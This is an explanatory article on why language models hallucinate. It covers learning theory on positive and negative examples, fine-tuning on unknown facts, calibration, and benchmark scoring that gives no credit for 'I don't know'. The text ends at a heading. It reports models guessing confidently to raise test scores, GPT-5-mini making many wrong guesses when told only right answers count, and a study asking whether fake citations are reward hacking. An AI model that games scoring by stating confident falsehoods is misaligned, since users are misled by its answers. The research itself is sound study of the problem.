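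The Is-It-Valid bound still applies to models that represent a pattern badly. Kalai and colleagues use the example of the trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both end in "out of", so the model has to predict the next word the same way for each. If the two sentences are equally common, and these are the only two continuations, the model gets at least half of them wrong. More text would not help, because the model cannot use the "She" or "He" at the start of the sentence.

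Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a milder case. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-V3 got the count wrong, but DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, counts the Ds reliably by first spelling out the word. The two models probably had similar training data, so Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's error to the model rather than to missing information.

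Some questions have a definite answer that no practical program can find. For example, a model can't work out the original message from the encrypted one if the cipher is secure. It can still avoid error by answering "I don't know."

Models can also make errors on prompts unlike their training text. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text and that some models may get wrong. The theorems assume that questions come from the same distribution as in training, so real error rates may be higher than the bounds.

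The theorems also assume that the training text is true. Real corpora contain conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and base models reproduce some of them. Kalai and colleagues don't treat this formally, but they note that post-training reduces some of these errors. *PretrainRL* proposes that models also produce false statements because common facts crowd out rare ones.

### Testing the singleton bound

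Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the singleton rate, calibration and hallucination are related. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. Each training sample listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from IMDb. Miao and Kearns set the singleton rate by changing how often facts were repeated among 10,000 samples. They then generated 10,000 statements from each model and counted the false ones.

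Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0% of generated statements when the singleton rate was 0% to about 50% when it was 100%. The theory predicts an increase, but this wasn't a test of a calibrated model. If the bound held, miscalibration must have accounted for most of the gap of about 50 points between the two rates at a singleton rate of 100%. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate.

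Bigram models also make errors because they represent facts badly. After "drama", such a model may output the year of any drama in the training data, regardless of which film it has just named. Repeating a smaller number of facts leaves fewer to mix up, so some of the rise in hallucination may come from this mixing rather than from facts missing from the training data.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2 on invented biographies. Each biography gave a name and six other details, such as a birth date and an employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less and learned faster.

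The bound subtracts miscalibration, so a less calibrated model could hallucinate less. To test this, Miao and Kearns trained the smaller T5 model normally for two thirds of its training, then gave 5% of the examples ten times their usual weight. The hallucination rate in text generated without a prompt fell by roughly 40%. When they prompted the model for a particular fact, its error rate stayed about the same. Without the extra weight, that error rate kept falling slowly, but the hallucination rate remained higher.

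The model therefore hallucinated less without gaining knowledge. Miao and Kearns think it became more likely to generate the facts it had learned with high confidence and less likely to generate claims it was uncertain about. They warn that it might repeat those facts too often, making its output less varied.

The effect was much smaller in GPT-2, which has the decoder-only design common in chatbots. Extra weight early in training reduced hallucination by 8–10%, but extra weight late in training increased it. Miscalibration can allow a model to hallucinate less, but the wrong kind can make it hallucinate more. The experiments also used small models and invented facts, so they support the direction of the theory but don't show how much of a current chatbot's hallucination rate comes from singletons.

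### Which models the bound applies to

Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database for a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and it answers everything else with "I don't know". Its responses look nothing like ordinary training text, so its δ is large and the bound no longer implies any errors. It would be of little use as a general assistant, but it shows that the theorem does not make hallucination inevitable.

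Post-training can likewise move a model away from the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-trained assistant to have a large δ, and they attribute its remaining hallucinations partly to tests that give no credit for abstaining. *Paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a commentary on the 2025 paper, describes a small check of this. When asked for Kalai's birthday, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both indicated that they did not know it. DeepSeek's default model invented a date three times, but it abstained when the prompt explicitly allowed it to say that it didn't know, so missing knowledge does not fully explain why it guessed.

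The commentary's author, who had read only the paper's abstract and introduction, also suspected that the link between generation and classification might be trivial, since a cutoff turns any probability into a classifier. The author was not convinced that random facts are the reason models hallucinate, either. The proof is indeed short, and it does not show that any particular error is hard to avoid. That depends on the misclassification rate, which the arbitrary-facts model derives only for facts without a pattern. The doubt about random facts is stronger, as the invented references suggest.

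Giving up calibration does not prevent hallucination if the model still makes new statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used Kalai and Vempala's framework to study the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. They proved that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, because few of the possible unseen statements are true and the model has no way to separate them from the false ones. More training data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in such a model.

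Their result depends on assuming that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for sums, where a model can learn the rule and correctly answer a problem it has never seen. The framework also defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training text could produce. If a model trained on Wikipedia made a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain, the statement would count as a hallucination.

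Other researchers argue that hallucination is inevitable. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) attributes it to the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, which on this view is built to produce plausible text and has no mechanism for checking claims against evidence. The paper cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can learn every computable function, so each must give a wrong output for some input. But that proof applies to any computable system, so it doesn't show that transformers in particular are the cause. It also counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, so the system with the fixed list hallucinates whenever it says "I don't know" to a question that has an answer.

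Suzuki and colleagues replied to Xu and colleagues that errors can be unavoidable in principle and still be rare enough to ignore in practice. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts this when the questions are fully consistent with the training data, but argues that hallucination remains inevitable in an open world, where questions may not be consistent with that data. Kalai and colleagues would answer that a model can abstain there too, although it would first have to detect that the question is unfamiliar.

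In this theory, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing both cause hallucinations, but the theory does not measure how much each contributes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes an experiment to separate them by comparing requests about obscure but real material with requests that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in both cases, but the honest response would differ between them.

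## What a learner can and cannot infer from true statements alone

The singleton bound concerns facts missing from the training text. The positive-only hypothesis can be stated mathematically, using theory that goes back to 1967, for a learner that eventually sees every true statement and never a false one. Whether this learner still needs examples marked as false to tell truth from falsehood depends on the task. From true examples alone, it can eventually produce new true statements, but in general it can't cover all the truths without error or check whether another model's statements are all true.

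### Gold's game

E. Mark Gold described the problem as a game about learning a language, where a language is a set of strings. The learner has a list of candidate languages. An adversary picks one as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually reveal every string. After each string, the learner names the candidate it thinks is the target, and nobody tells it whether the guess was right. The learner identifies the target "in the limit" if, from some point on, it always names the right language.

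Gold was thinking about how children learn language. Some psycholinguists claimed that infants learn grammar from correct sentences alone, but *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes this as now contentious. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) applies Gold's game to facts. It replaces strings with statements, and each candidate language is the set of all statements that are true in one possible world. A statement outside the target language is a hallucination.

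Suppose numbers stand for statements, and the set of true statements is {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} or another set in that sequence. A learner that always guesses the set ending at the largest number it has seen will eventually settle on the right one, because the largest number in the true set must appear at some point.

No learner can win if the candidates also include the set of all positive whole numbers. The adversary begins by repeating 1. Because the target might be {1}, a successful learner must eventually guess {1}. The adversary then repeats 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, then adds 3, and so on. If the learner never makes the next guess, the adversary keeps repeating the same numbers, and the learner has failed on that finite set. If the learner always makes the next guess, the adversary reveals every number. The target is then the set of all numbers, but the learner has guessed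 a finite set infinitely many times. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives this proof for any endless chain of growing languages combined with the language that contains them all.

True strings will eventually correct a learner that guesses too small a set of strings, because one of them will fall outside it. If the set is too large, every true string fits, and only a string known to be false could expose the error.

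Johnson points out that Gold's theorem covers every possible learner, including those that treat the absence of an example as evidence. After seeing a hundred numbers, none above 5, such a learner could infer that the target probably stops at 5, but the adversary can always reveal a larger number later.

Real training text doesn't come from an adversary, and an example's absence can be strong evidence that it isn't in the target if the learner knows how the examples were drawn. If 6 were in the target and the numbers 1 to 6 were equally likely, the chance of 100 draws without a 6 would be about 1 in 80 million. But a learner that doesn't know the distribution still can't identify these collections from random examples, according to a 1988 result by the computer scientist Dana Angluin, cited in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024). The number 6 might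 be in the target but extremely rare. A model has the same trouble with obscure facts, since a true statement that almost nobody writes down is about as rare in the text as a false one.

In 1980 Angluin had worked out exactly which collections a learner can identify. Each language L in the collection needs a "tell-tale", a finite set T of its own strings such that no other language L′ in the collection satisfies

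$$T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L$$

A tell-tale for a language L is a finite subset of L that no smaller candidate inside L contains, so once the learner has seen it, guessing L can't be an overgeneralization. Suppose the candidates are the set of all positive whole numbers and the sets {1, …, m} for every m. The tell-tale for {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} is {5}. The set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers also fits inside {1, …, m}, where m is its largest member. Few infinite collections of interest have a tell-tale for every member. Gold had already shown that the regular languages, one of the simplest families in computer science, can't be identified from true statements alone.

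### Producing true statements without identifying the target

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, used the same game but changed the learner's goal from naming the target language to generating new strings from it. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every string it outputs belongs to the target and has not yet been shown by the adversary. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages. A collection is countable if its languages can be numbered first, second, third and so on, and the languages must be infinite because otherwise the learner would run out of new strings.

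This result contradicts the strongest version of the positive-only hypothesis, which *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* informally describes as the idea that enough positive data should make hallucinations disappear.

Suppose the target is a sequence of whole numbers with a fixed step that continues upward forever and may or may not have a first number. Once the learner has seen 10 and 14, it knows that the step divides 4, so 18, 22 and 26 must also belong to the target. The learner can keep listing correct numbers this way forever, although it can never be sure where the sequence begins or whether it has a beginning.

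Other collections need a cleverer method. The obvious one is to go down the list and generate from the first candidate that contains all the examples so far. This can fail because the learner may get stuck on a candidate that is larger than the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner is more careful:

1. At step t, it takes the first t candidates and drops any that lack one of the examples.
2. It keeps a remaining candidate only if that candidate lies inside every remaining candidate before it on the list.
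3. It outputs a new string from the last candidate it has kept.

The kept candidates form a chain, each contained in the one before. Any candidate listed before the target that doesn't contain the whole target will eventually lack one of the examples and drop out. Once all of these are gone, the target stays in the chain. The last candidate is then either the target or a subset of it, so all its strings are true. The learner can therefore produce true strings even though it never finds out which candidate is the target.

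### Validity and breadth

The method avoids errors by moving to smaller candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that it may end up generating from a smaller and smaller part of the target, and they asked whether a learner could avoid errors and still cover the whole target.

A variation on the number example shows the problem. Each candidate language except the last contains all whole numbers up to some positive limit, including zero and the negatives, so that every language is infinite. The last candidate is again the set of all whole numbers.

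| What the learner can output | If the target stops at 5 | If the target is all whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Only negative numbers | No errors, misses 0 to 5 | No errors, misses 0 and all positive numbers |
| Everything up to the largest number seen | No errors, eventually complete | No errors, always misses infinitely many |
| All whole numbers | Complete, but also outputs 6, 7, 8 and so on | No errors, complete |

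No learner can be both valid and complete for every target in this collection. The adversary from Gold's game can defeat any learner by revealing only numbers up to 1 until the learner's possible outputs are exactly the numbers up to 1, then doing the same with numbers up to 2, and so on.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved the same for every collection that a learner can't identify. If a generator's possible outputs eventually matched the target exactly, another algorithm could identify the target by testing which strings the generator can produce. Gold and Angluin's results rule that out for these collections. The proof requires a way to test whether the generator can produce a given string, and they show that one exists for any system that generates text token by token, as language models do. Later work used a variant of Angluin's condition to remove this requirement.

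A generator whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing still fails on these collections, even if it is allowed to miss any finite number of true strings.

A different measure of breadth gives a more hopeful result. Kalavasis and colleagues consider what the generator could output at a single moment, while Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei count the strings it outputs over the whole game. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that, for every countable collection, Kleinberg and Wei's latest algorithm makes only finitely many errors and covers at least half of the target, measured as a long-run density. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the learner gets no credit for repeating the adversary's examples, which may make up the other half.

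True examples can therefore support generation that is both valid and broad. They can't guarantee complete coverage, but no chatbot needs it. The trade-off between validity and breadth still matters in practice because users choose the questions. A chatbot that keeps to a safe subset of true statements must abstain on all other questions, including some it could have answered correctly.

Negative examples remove the trade-off. Gold proved that a learner can identify the target in any countable collection if it sees every string, true or false, with a correct label. The learner guesses the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate differs from the target on at least one string, and the learner drops that candidate when the string arrives. Only finitely many candidates come before the target, so the learner eventually reaches it and stays there.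 In the number example, "5 is true" and "6 is false" are enough to identify the target.

Once the learner has identified the target, it can generate all of it and nothing else. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training. This result favours the positive-only hypothesis more directly than any other in the theory.

### Detecting another model's hallucinations

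Karbasi and colleagues studied a detector that must decide whether everything a given model can output is true. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model is able to produce a particular string. It succeeds if its verdict is right from some point on. They proved that a detector can succeed for a countable collection of possible targets exactly when a learner can identify the target from true statements.

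The proof is simple in one direction. A detector that can identify the target language checks the model's outputs against it, testing more strings at each step. Conversely, a learner can treat each candidate language as a model and run the detector on it. The detector eventually rejects any candidate that contains false statements, and the learner drops any candidate that lacks a true statement once that statement appears. The first candidate to survive both tests is the target.

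Suppose again that the target is either one of the finite sets {1, …, n} or the set of all positive numbers, and that the model can output every positive number. The model hallucinates if the target is any of the finite sets, but not if it is the set of all positive numbers. The adversary repeats 1 until the detector outputs "hallucination", which it must eventually do because the target could be {1}. Then the adversary adds 2 and waits for the same output, and so on. If this continues forever, the target is the set of all positive numbers, so the model never hallucinated, but the detector output "hallucination" infinitely many times.

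The paper mistakenly presents the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on as a collection for which detection is impossible. A learner can identify the target by taking the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen, so detection is possible by the paper's own theorem.

With labelled false statements, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. The detector answers "no hallucination" until it sees a string labelled false that the model can produce, and answers "hallucination" from then on. If all the model's outputs are true, no such string exists and the detector is right from the start. If the model can produce a falsehood, the detector will eventually see that falsehood labelled false. For example, when the target is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and the model can output every number, the detector changes its answer as soon as it sees 6 or any larger number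 labelled false.

This proof relies heavily on the assumption that someone will eventually label every false statement. The detector only checks the model's outputs against a growing list of known falsehoods. It ignores the true examples and learns nothing about what makes a statement false. Until someone labels one of the model's errors, the detector reports that the model makes none, and there is no way to tell whether it has waited long enough. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it could still work if some labels were wrong.

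The definition of hallucination is also strict, because a model counts as hallucinating if it could produce even one false output. A standard language model gives every string at least a tiny probability, so all such models would count. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether a detector could tell if the density of hallucinations is above some threshold, which would be closer to what users want to know.

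The impossibility result also does not explain why models hallucinate, because it is about detecting falsehoods, not producing them. In the example with fixed steps, a learner can generate correct numbers forever from true examples, even though no detector given the same examples could check every model.

### Pairs without labels

A learner may need to know which of two statements is false, not just that one of them is. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, studied pairs in which exactly one statement is true but the learner isn't told which. Suppose there are two possible worlds with no true statements in common. One statement known to be true would settle which world is real. But if every pair takes one statement from each world, the pairs fit both worlds equally well, however many the learner sees.

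When the data contain no errors, any collection that a learner can identify from such pairs can also be identified from true statements, but some collections can be identified only from true statements. Errors can give pairs the advantage. Suppose that every statement except one is true. If the true examples may include a single false statement, an adversary can list every statement, and the learner cannot tell which one is false. Every correct pair, however, contains the false statement, so the learner can find it even if a finite number of pairs are wrong.

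The pairs in preference training show which answer is better, so they are more informative than pairs without that label. For error-free data, the formal benefit of negative examples therefore comes more from the label marking them as false than from their contrast with true statements.

### Unlimited data

All these results allow the learner any finite number of examples. *Language Generation* (2025) points out that the number needed can depend arbitrarily on the target and on the order of the examples, so the theory of generation in the limit gives no meaningful estimate of how much data a learner needs. Even with only two candidate languages, there may be no fixed number of examples that is always enough to identify the target. If one language contains all strings and the other only strings of even length, a learner that has seen a billion even-length strings still can't rule out that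 the next one will have odd length.

Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, let the learner also ask whether particular strings belong to the target. Only an unlimited number of questions lets it generate from collections that were previously out of reach, but a few questions can still reduce the number of examples it needs. For finite collections, *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives a bound in which asking f questions has the same effect as removing f candidates from the collection.

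Bai and colleagues also found that, for some collections, a single false string among the examples makes generation impossible. Web text contains many falsehoods, so the guarantees for true examples don't carry over directly to pretraining.

The impossibility results need the same caution. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetic truth, a limit that causes no trouble for actual calculators. Gold's theorem similarly depends on orders of examples that a child may never meet, so Johnson concludes that it does not show that children need negative evidence. The theorem shows that true examples alone are not enough in some cases, which may or may not include the ones that matter, so it doesn't show that language models need negative evidence either.

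### How much one negative example is worth

In the number game, "6 is false" eliminates infinitely many candidates, because any set that contains a larger number also contains 6. Arbitrary facts have no such structure. If all 365 birthdays are equally likely, ruling out one date gives

$$\log_2 \frac{365}{364} \approx 0.004 \text{ bits}$$

of information, while stating the right date gives log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. That is roughly 2,150 times as much. It would take all 364 wrong dates to match the one true statement.

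If there is an endless supply of people with arbitrary birthdays, every way of assigning dates to them is a separate candidate. There are uncountably many candidates, so the theorems about countable collections don't apply. Statements about other people's birthdays, whether labelled true or false, don't help a learner predict a new person's birthday.

A negative example provides more information when the model gives the false answer a higher probability. Ruling out an answer with probability p provides −log₂(1 − p) bits. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.30 as the capital of Australia, learning that this is wrong provides about 0.5 bits. At a probability of 0.90, it provides about 3.3 bits. Negative examples should therefore be most useful for correcting false answers that the model considers very likely.

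That fits Alansari and Luqman's argument that a model trained without negative examples may fail to correct common misconceptions. But the tenfold advantage they cite is weak evidence about pretraining. It matches Hamdan and Yuret's result, which came from training an existing model to choose between given answers.

Stating the right answer is always at least as informative as ruling out a wrong one, because it rules out the wrong one too. If negative examples improve a model more than positive ones, the reason must be how training uses them, not the information they give about the answer.

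For arbitrary facts, negative examples can mainly teach a model to abstain. Suppose a model guesses the birthdays of 1,000 people it has no record of, and someone marks each guess right or wrong. About three will be right. Together, the marks on the 997 wrong guesses give about 4 bits of information about birthdays, less than half of what one correct date would provide. They are much stronger evidence that the model is right less than 1% of the time when it has no record of the person. That pattern also applies to people outside the 1,000, but the model can use it only if it can tell whether it has a record of someone.

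## How fine-tuning and test scoring encourage guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but parts of it encourage the model to guess instead. Fine-tuning on new facts can make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Tests and rewards that give no credit for "I don't know" favour models that guess.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

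People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning usually can't tell which facts the model has already learned. If an example contains a birthday the model never learned, fine-tuning still makes the model more likely to output that date. Goldberg and the forum post on behavior cloning both raised the possibility that this trains a model to state things it hasn't learned.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, using short factual questions. They put each question to the model ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. Each time they recorded the answer the model produces without random sampling (its top answer) and 16 random samples. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

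| Category | The model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer always right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer sometimes right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never right, but some samples are | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

For example, the model placed Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never in Hubbard County, so that question was Unknown.

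The team fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts. None of the test questions appeared in training, so the model had to answer them from what it learned in pretraining. It answered every question, so each percentage point of lost accuracy is one more wrong answer per 100 questions.

The model learned the known examples quickly and the Unknown ones slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. At that point, removing the Unknown examples from the dataset made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and the Unknown examples had done clear damage. The effect is easiest to see in models trained on only one category:

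| Training examples | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, stopped early | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The model trained on Unknown facts wrongly answered 44% of the questions that the base model had always got right. The best training examples were facts that the model knew unreliably, probably because they taught it to retrieve such facts.

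A linear regression fitted the results well (R² = 0.86). Learning unknown examples equal to 10% of the dataset lowered test accuracy by about 0.8 points, while learning the same number of known examples raised it by about 0.7. The loss was 0.3 points on kinds of question that were absent from training, so training on questions about where places are could cause errors on questions about who founded a company.

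Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the Unknown examples with "I don't know". With half the dataset Unknown, the model trained on the original answers got 39 of every 100 test questions right and 61 wrong after 50 passes. The relabelled version got 34 right and 21 wrong, and abstained on the rest. It gained no knowledge, but it made about a third as many errors. The training was still ordinary SFT, in which the model learns to imitate example text, so a model can learn to abstain without negative examples. The method does require testing the model first to find out which facts it lacks.

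### Lost knowledge or learned guessing

The experiment used one model and short answers, and early stopping prevented most of the harm. Later work found damage after shorter training. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. The researchers continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B on some of these people, so that the model knew them, and withheld the others. They then fine-tuned the model, usually for three passes, on questions about all four attributes.

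When every example about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people the model knew. Accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on real-world questions. The harm was much smaller when unknown people replaced only a small share of the examples about one attribute and the known examples stayed, with accuracy falling only gradually. Without those known examples, even a few unknown ones caused severe errors. The overall share of new facts therefore does not fully indicate the risk, because a mostly familiar dataset could still contain one type of fact that is entirely new. Adding a few known examples near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

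These errors have two possible explanations. The model might learn from the examples to answer even when it doesn't know the answer, or learning new facts might overwrite old ones. Gekhman and colleagues favoured the first, because the damage spread to unrelated kinds of question. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for the second. It reproduced the original effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. As a Qwen model learned 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on known facts left out of the fine-tuning data peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points.

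They then taught models invented facts about two kinds of names. Some looked like real names, such as "Bergadena" for a city in Greece, and others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The realistic names caused errors about real cities such as Milan, and the errors increased with the number of new facts, while a million facts about random codes did almost no harm. If the errors came from learning to answer regardless of knowledge, both kinds of names should have done similar harm. If they came from running out of room for facts, only the number of new facts should have mattered. New facts therefore seem to interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

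This is strong evidence about why models forget facts, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing on questions they could never answer. Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so their measure excludes those questions. The "I don't know" experiment provides more direct evidence about them, because changing the answers to the Unknown examples changed how often the model abstained. Forgetting and learned guessing could both occur in the same training run.

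Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies, neither of which uses negative examples. The first updates only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts. It kept 93% accuracy on the known facts held out of training, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The second remedy, self-distillation, also lets the model learn new facts. The team trained the model for one pass on known facts and saved a copy. For the rest of training, an extra term in the loss penalized differences between the model's token probabilities and those of the saved copy. Accuracy on the held-out known facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning.

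The damage was smaller on Alpaca, a real dataset of instructions and answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 of its examples cut accuracy on held-out facts by 7.4 points from the peak, leaving it 2.6 points below the base model. With self-distillation, accuracy fell 1.7 points from the peak and ended above the base model. The effect of fine-tuning on unknown facts is well established, but these results suggest that it explains a modest share of errors after ordinary instruction training. Some developers already try to avoid this effect. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining.

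### Preference training and calibration

Preference training rewards the answers that a judge rates higher. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a reward model trained to predict people's choices. If the judge rates a specific wrong answer above an honest "I don't know", training makes guessing more likely.

WildBench, a test in which language models grade replies to real users, may score an abstention lower than a partly false answer, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Its grading instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a "fair" reply, even if it contains factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that language-model graders sometimes accept long but incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. WildBench is a test and not a source of training data, so this is only indirect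 evidence about fine-tuning, but a reward model trained on such grades would probably learn to prefer partly false answers to abstentions.

As Kalai and colleagues note, preference training can also remove some common misconceptions, although standard DPO has increased hallucination in other experiments.

The effect of post-training on calibration looks more consistent. In OpenAI's 2023 plots, GPT-4 was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning than before.

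One reason is that rewarding right answers favours extreme probabilities. Suppose that, on a model's evidence, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and B has a 40% chance. If the model samples answers in those proportions, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it will be right 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A towards 100%, which makes it overconfident by 40 points but reduces its errors. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, also said in a talk that post-training reduces both hallucination and calibration. So the GPT-4 plots are evidence of greater overconfidence, but they don't show that reinforcement learning made GPT-4 state more falsehoods.

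Later models were also poorly calibrated when asked to state their confidence in words or numbers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, most models had calibration errors above 70% in mid-2025. All reported accuracies were below 30%, so these models must have claimed high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. Kalai and colleagues warn against using calibration error as a hallucination rate. A model that gives only wrong answers and states 0% confidence in each has no calibration error.

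### Scoring that rewards guesses

Many tests use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right scores q on average, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever it has any chance of being right. A model that guessed 10,000 unknown birthdays would score about 27 points more on average than one that abstained, but it would also state more than 9,900 falsehoods.

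The 90% threshold, with its 9-point penalty, is one case of a general rule. To make models answer only when they have more than some probability t of being right, Kalai and colleagues propose stating t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error. The expected score from answering is then

$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty for an error is 1 point at t = 0.5, as in the Omniscience Index, and 3 points at t = 0.75. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile when q is above two thirds. The *Nature* version gives the correct value.

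Giving partial credit for abstentions has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t points and an error earns 0, then answering earns q points on average, where q is the probability of being right. The model should again answer only when q is above t. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also scored wrong answers below blank ones.

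Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, most of them from two public leaderboards, and found that all except WildBench used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a software patch works. The finding matters less for some of the nine than for others. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing a summary without commas, so it has little to do with guessing facts.

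*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that an extra hallucination test can't outweigh the many existing tests that reward guessing. A developer can add a test to stop a model from opening its replies with "Certainly", because avoiding that word doesn't lower its other scores. But a model that abstains more will lose points on nearly every test with binary grading. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing is still the better choice when the search finds nothing.

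Their argument also depends on test scores affecting how models behave. A public leaderboard doesn't update a model's weights, so it can affect behaviour only if developers train on similar rewards or use the scores to choose between models and methods. That is plausible, but the 2025 paper contains no training experiment, and Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical".

The *Nature* version adds an experiment on choosing between methods, again without training. Kalai and colleagues gave four models 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They then tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they disagree.

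| Of all SimpleQA questions | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, without the safeguard | 71% | 49% | 49% | 37% |
| Right, with it | 61% | 42% | 36% | 34% |
| Wrong, without the safeguard | 28% | 44% | 47% | 30% |
| Wrong, with it | 9% | 14% | 15% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors in three models and a third in the fourth, but it lowered accuracy in all four. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it improved every model's score, whether or not the question mentioned the penalty. When the question said there was no penalty, the safeguard improved accuracy slightly, but only because the researchers had changed it to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

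In the experiment, the four models abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at the 75% threshold means fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right. These models, released in 2025, were therefore still overconfident when the prompt stated exactly how sure they should be before answering.

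A model's error rate can depend heavily on its instructions. In the usual SimpleQA test, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. When it was told in the prompt that only right answers would count, the same model, with the same weights and knowledge, got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Assuming its answers to the questions it had already attempted stayed the same, only about 9% of the added guesses were right.

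Tests that state a confidence threshold don't reflect ordinary use well, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. A test without a stated threshold can measure whether a model accounts for how serious an error would be without being told, but the test's designer then has to decide how serious each error is.

Some evaluations now use net scores, including those from Anthropic and Artificial Analysis, but accuracy is still a common headline figure. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Other researchers have built penalties for errors into training rewards. This is a more direct test of whether scoring encourages guessing than a new leaderboard could be.

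### Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

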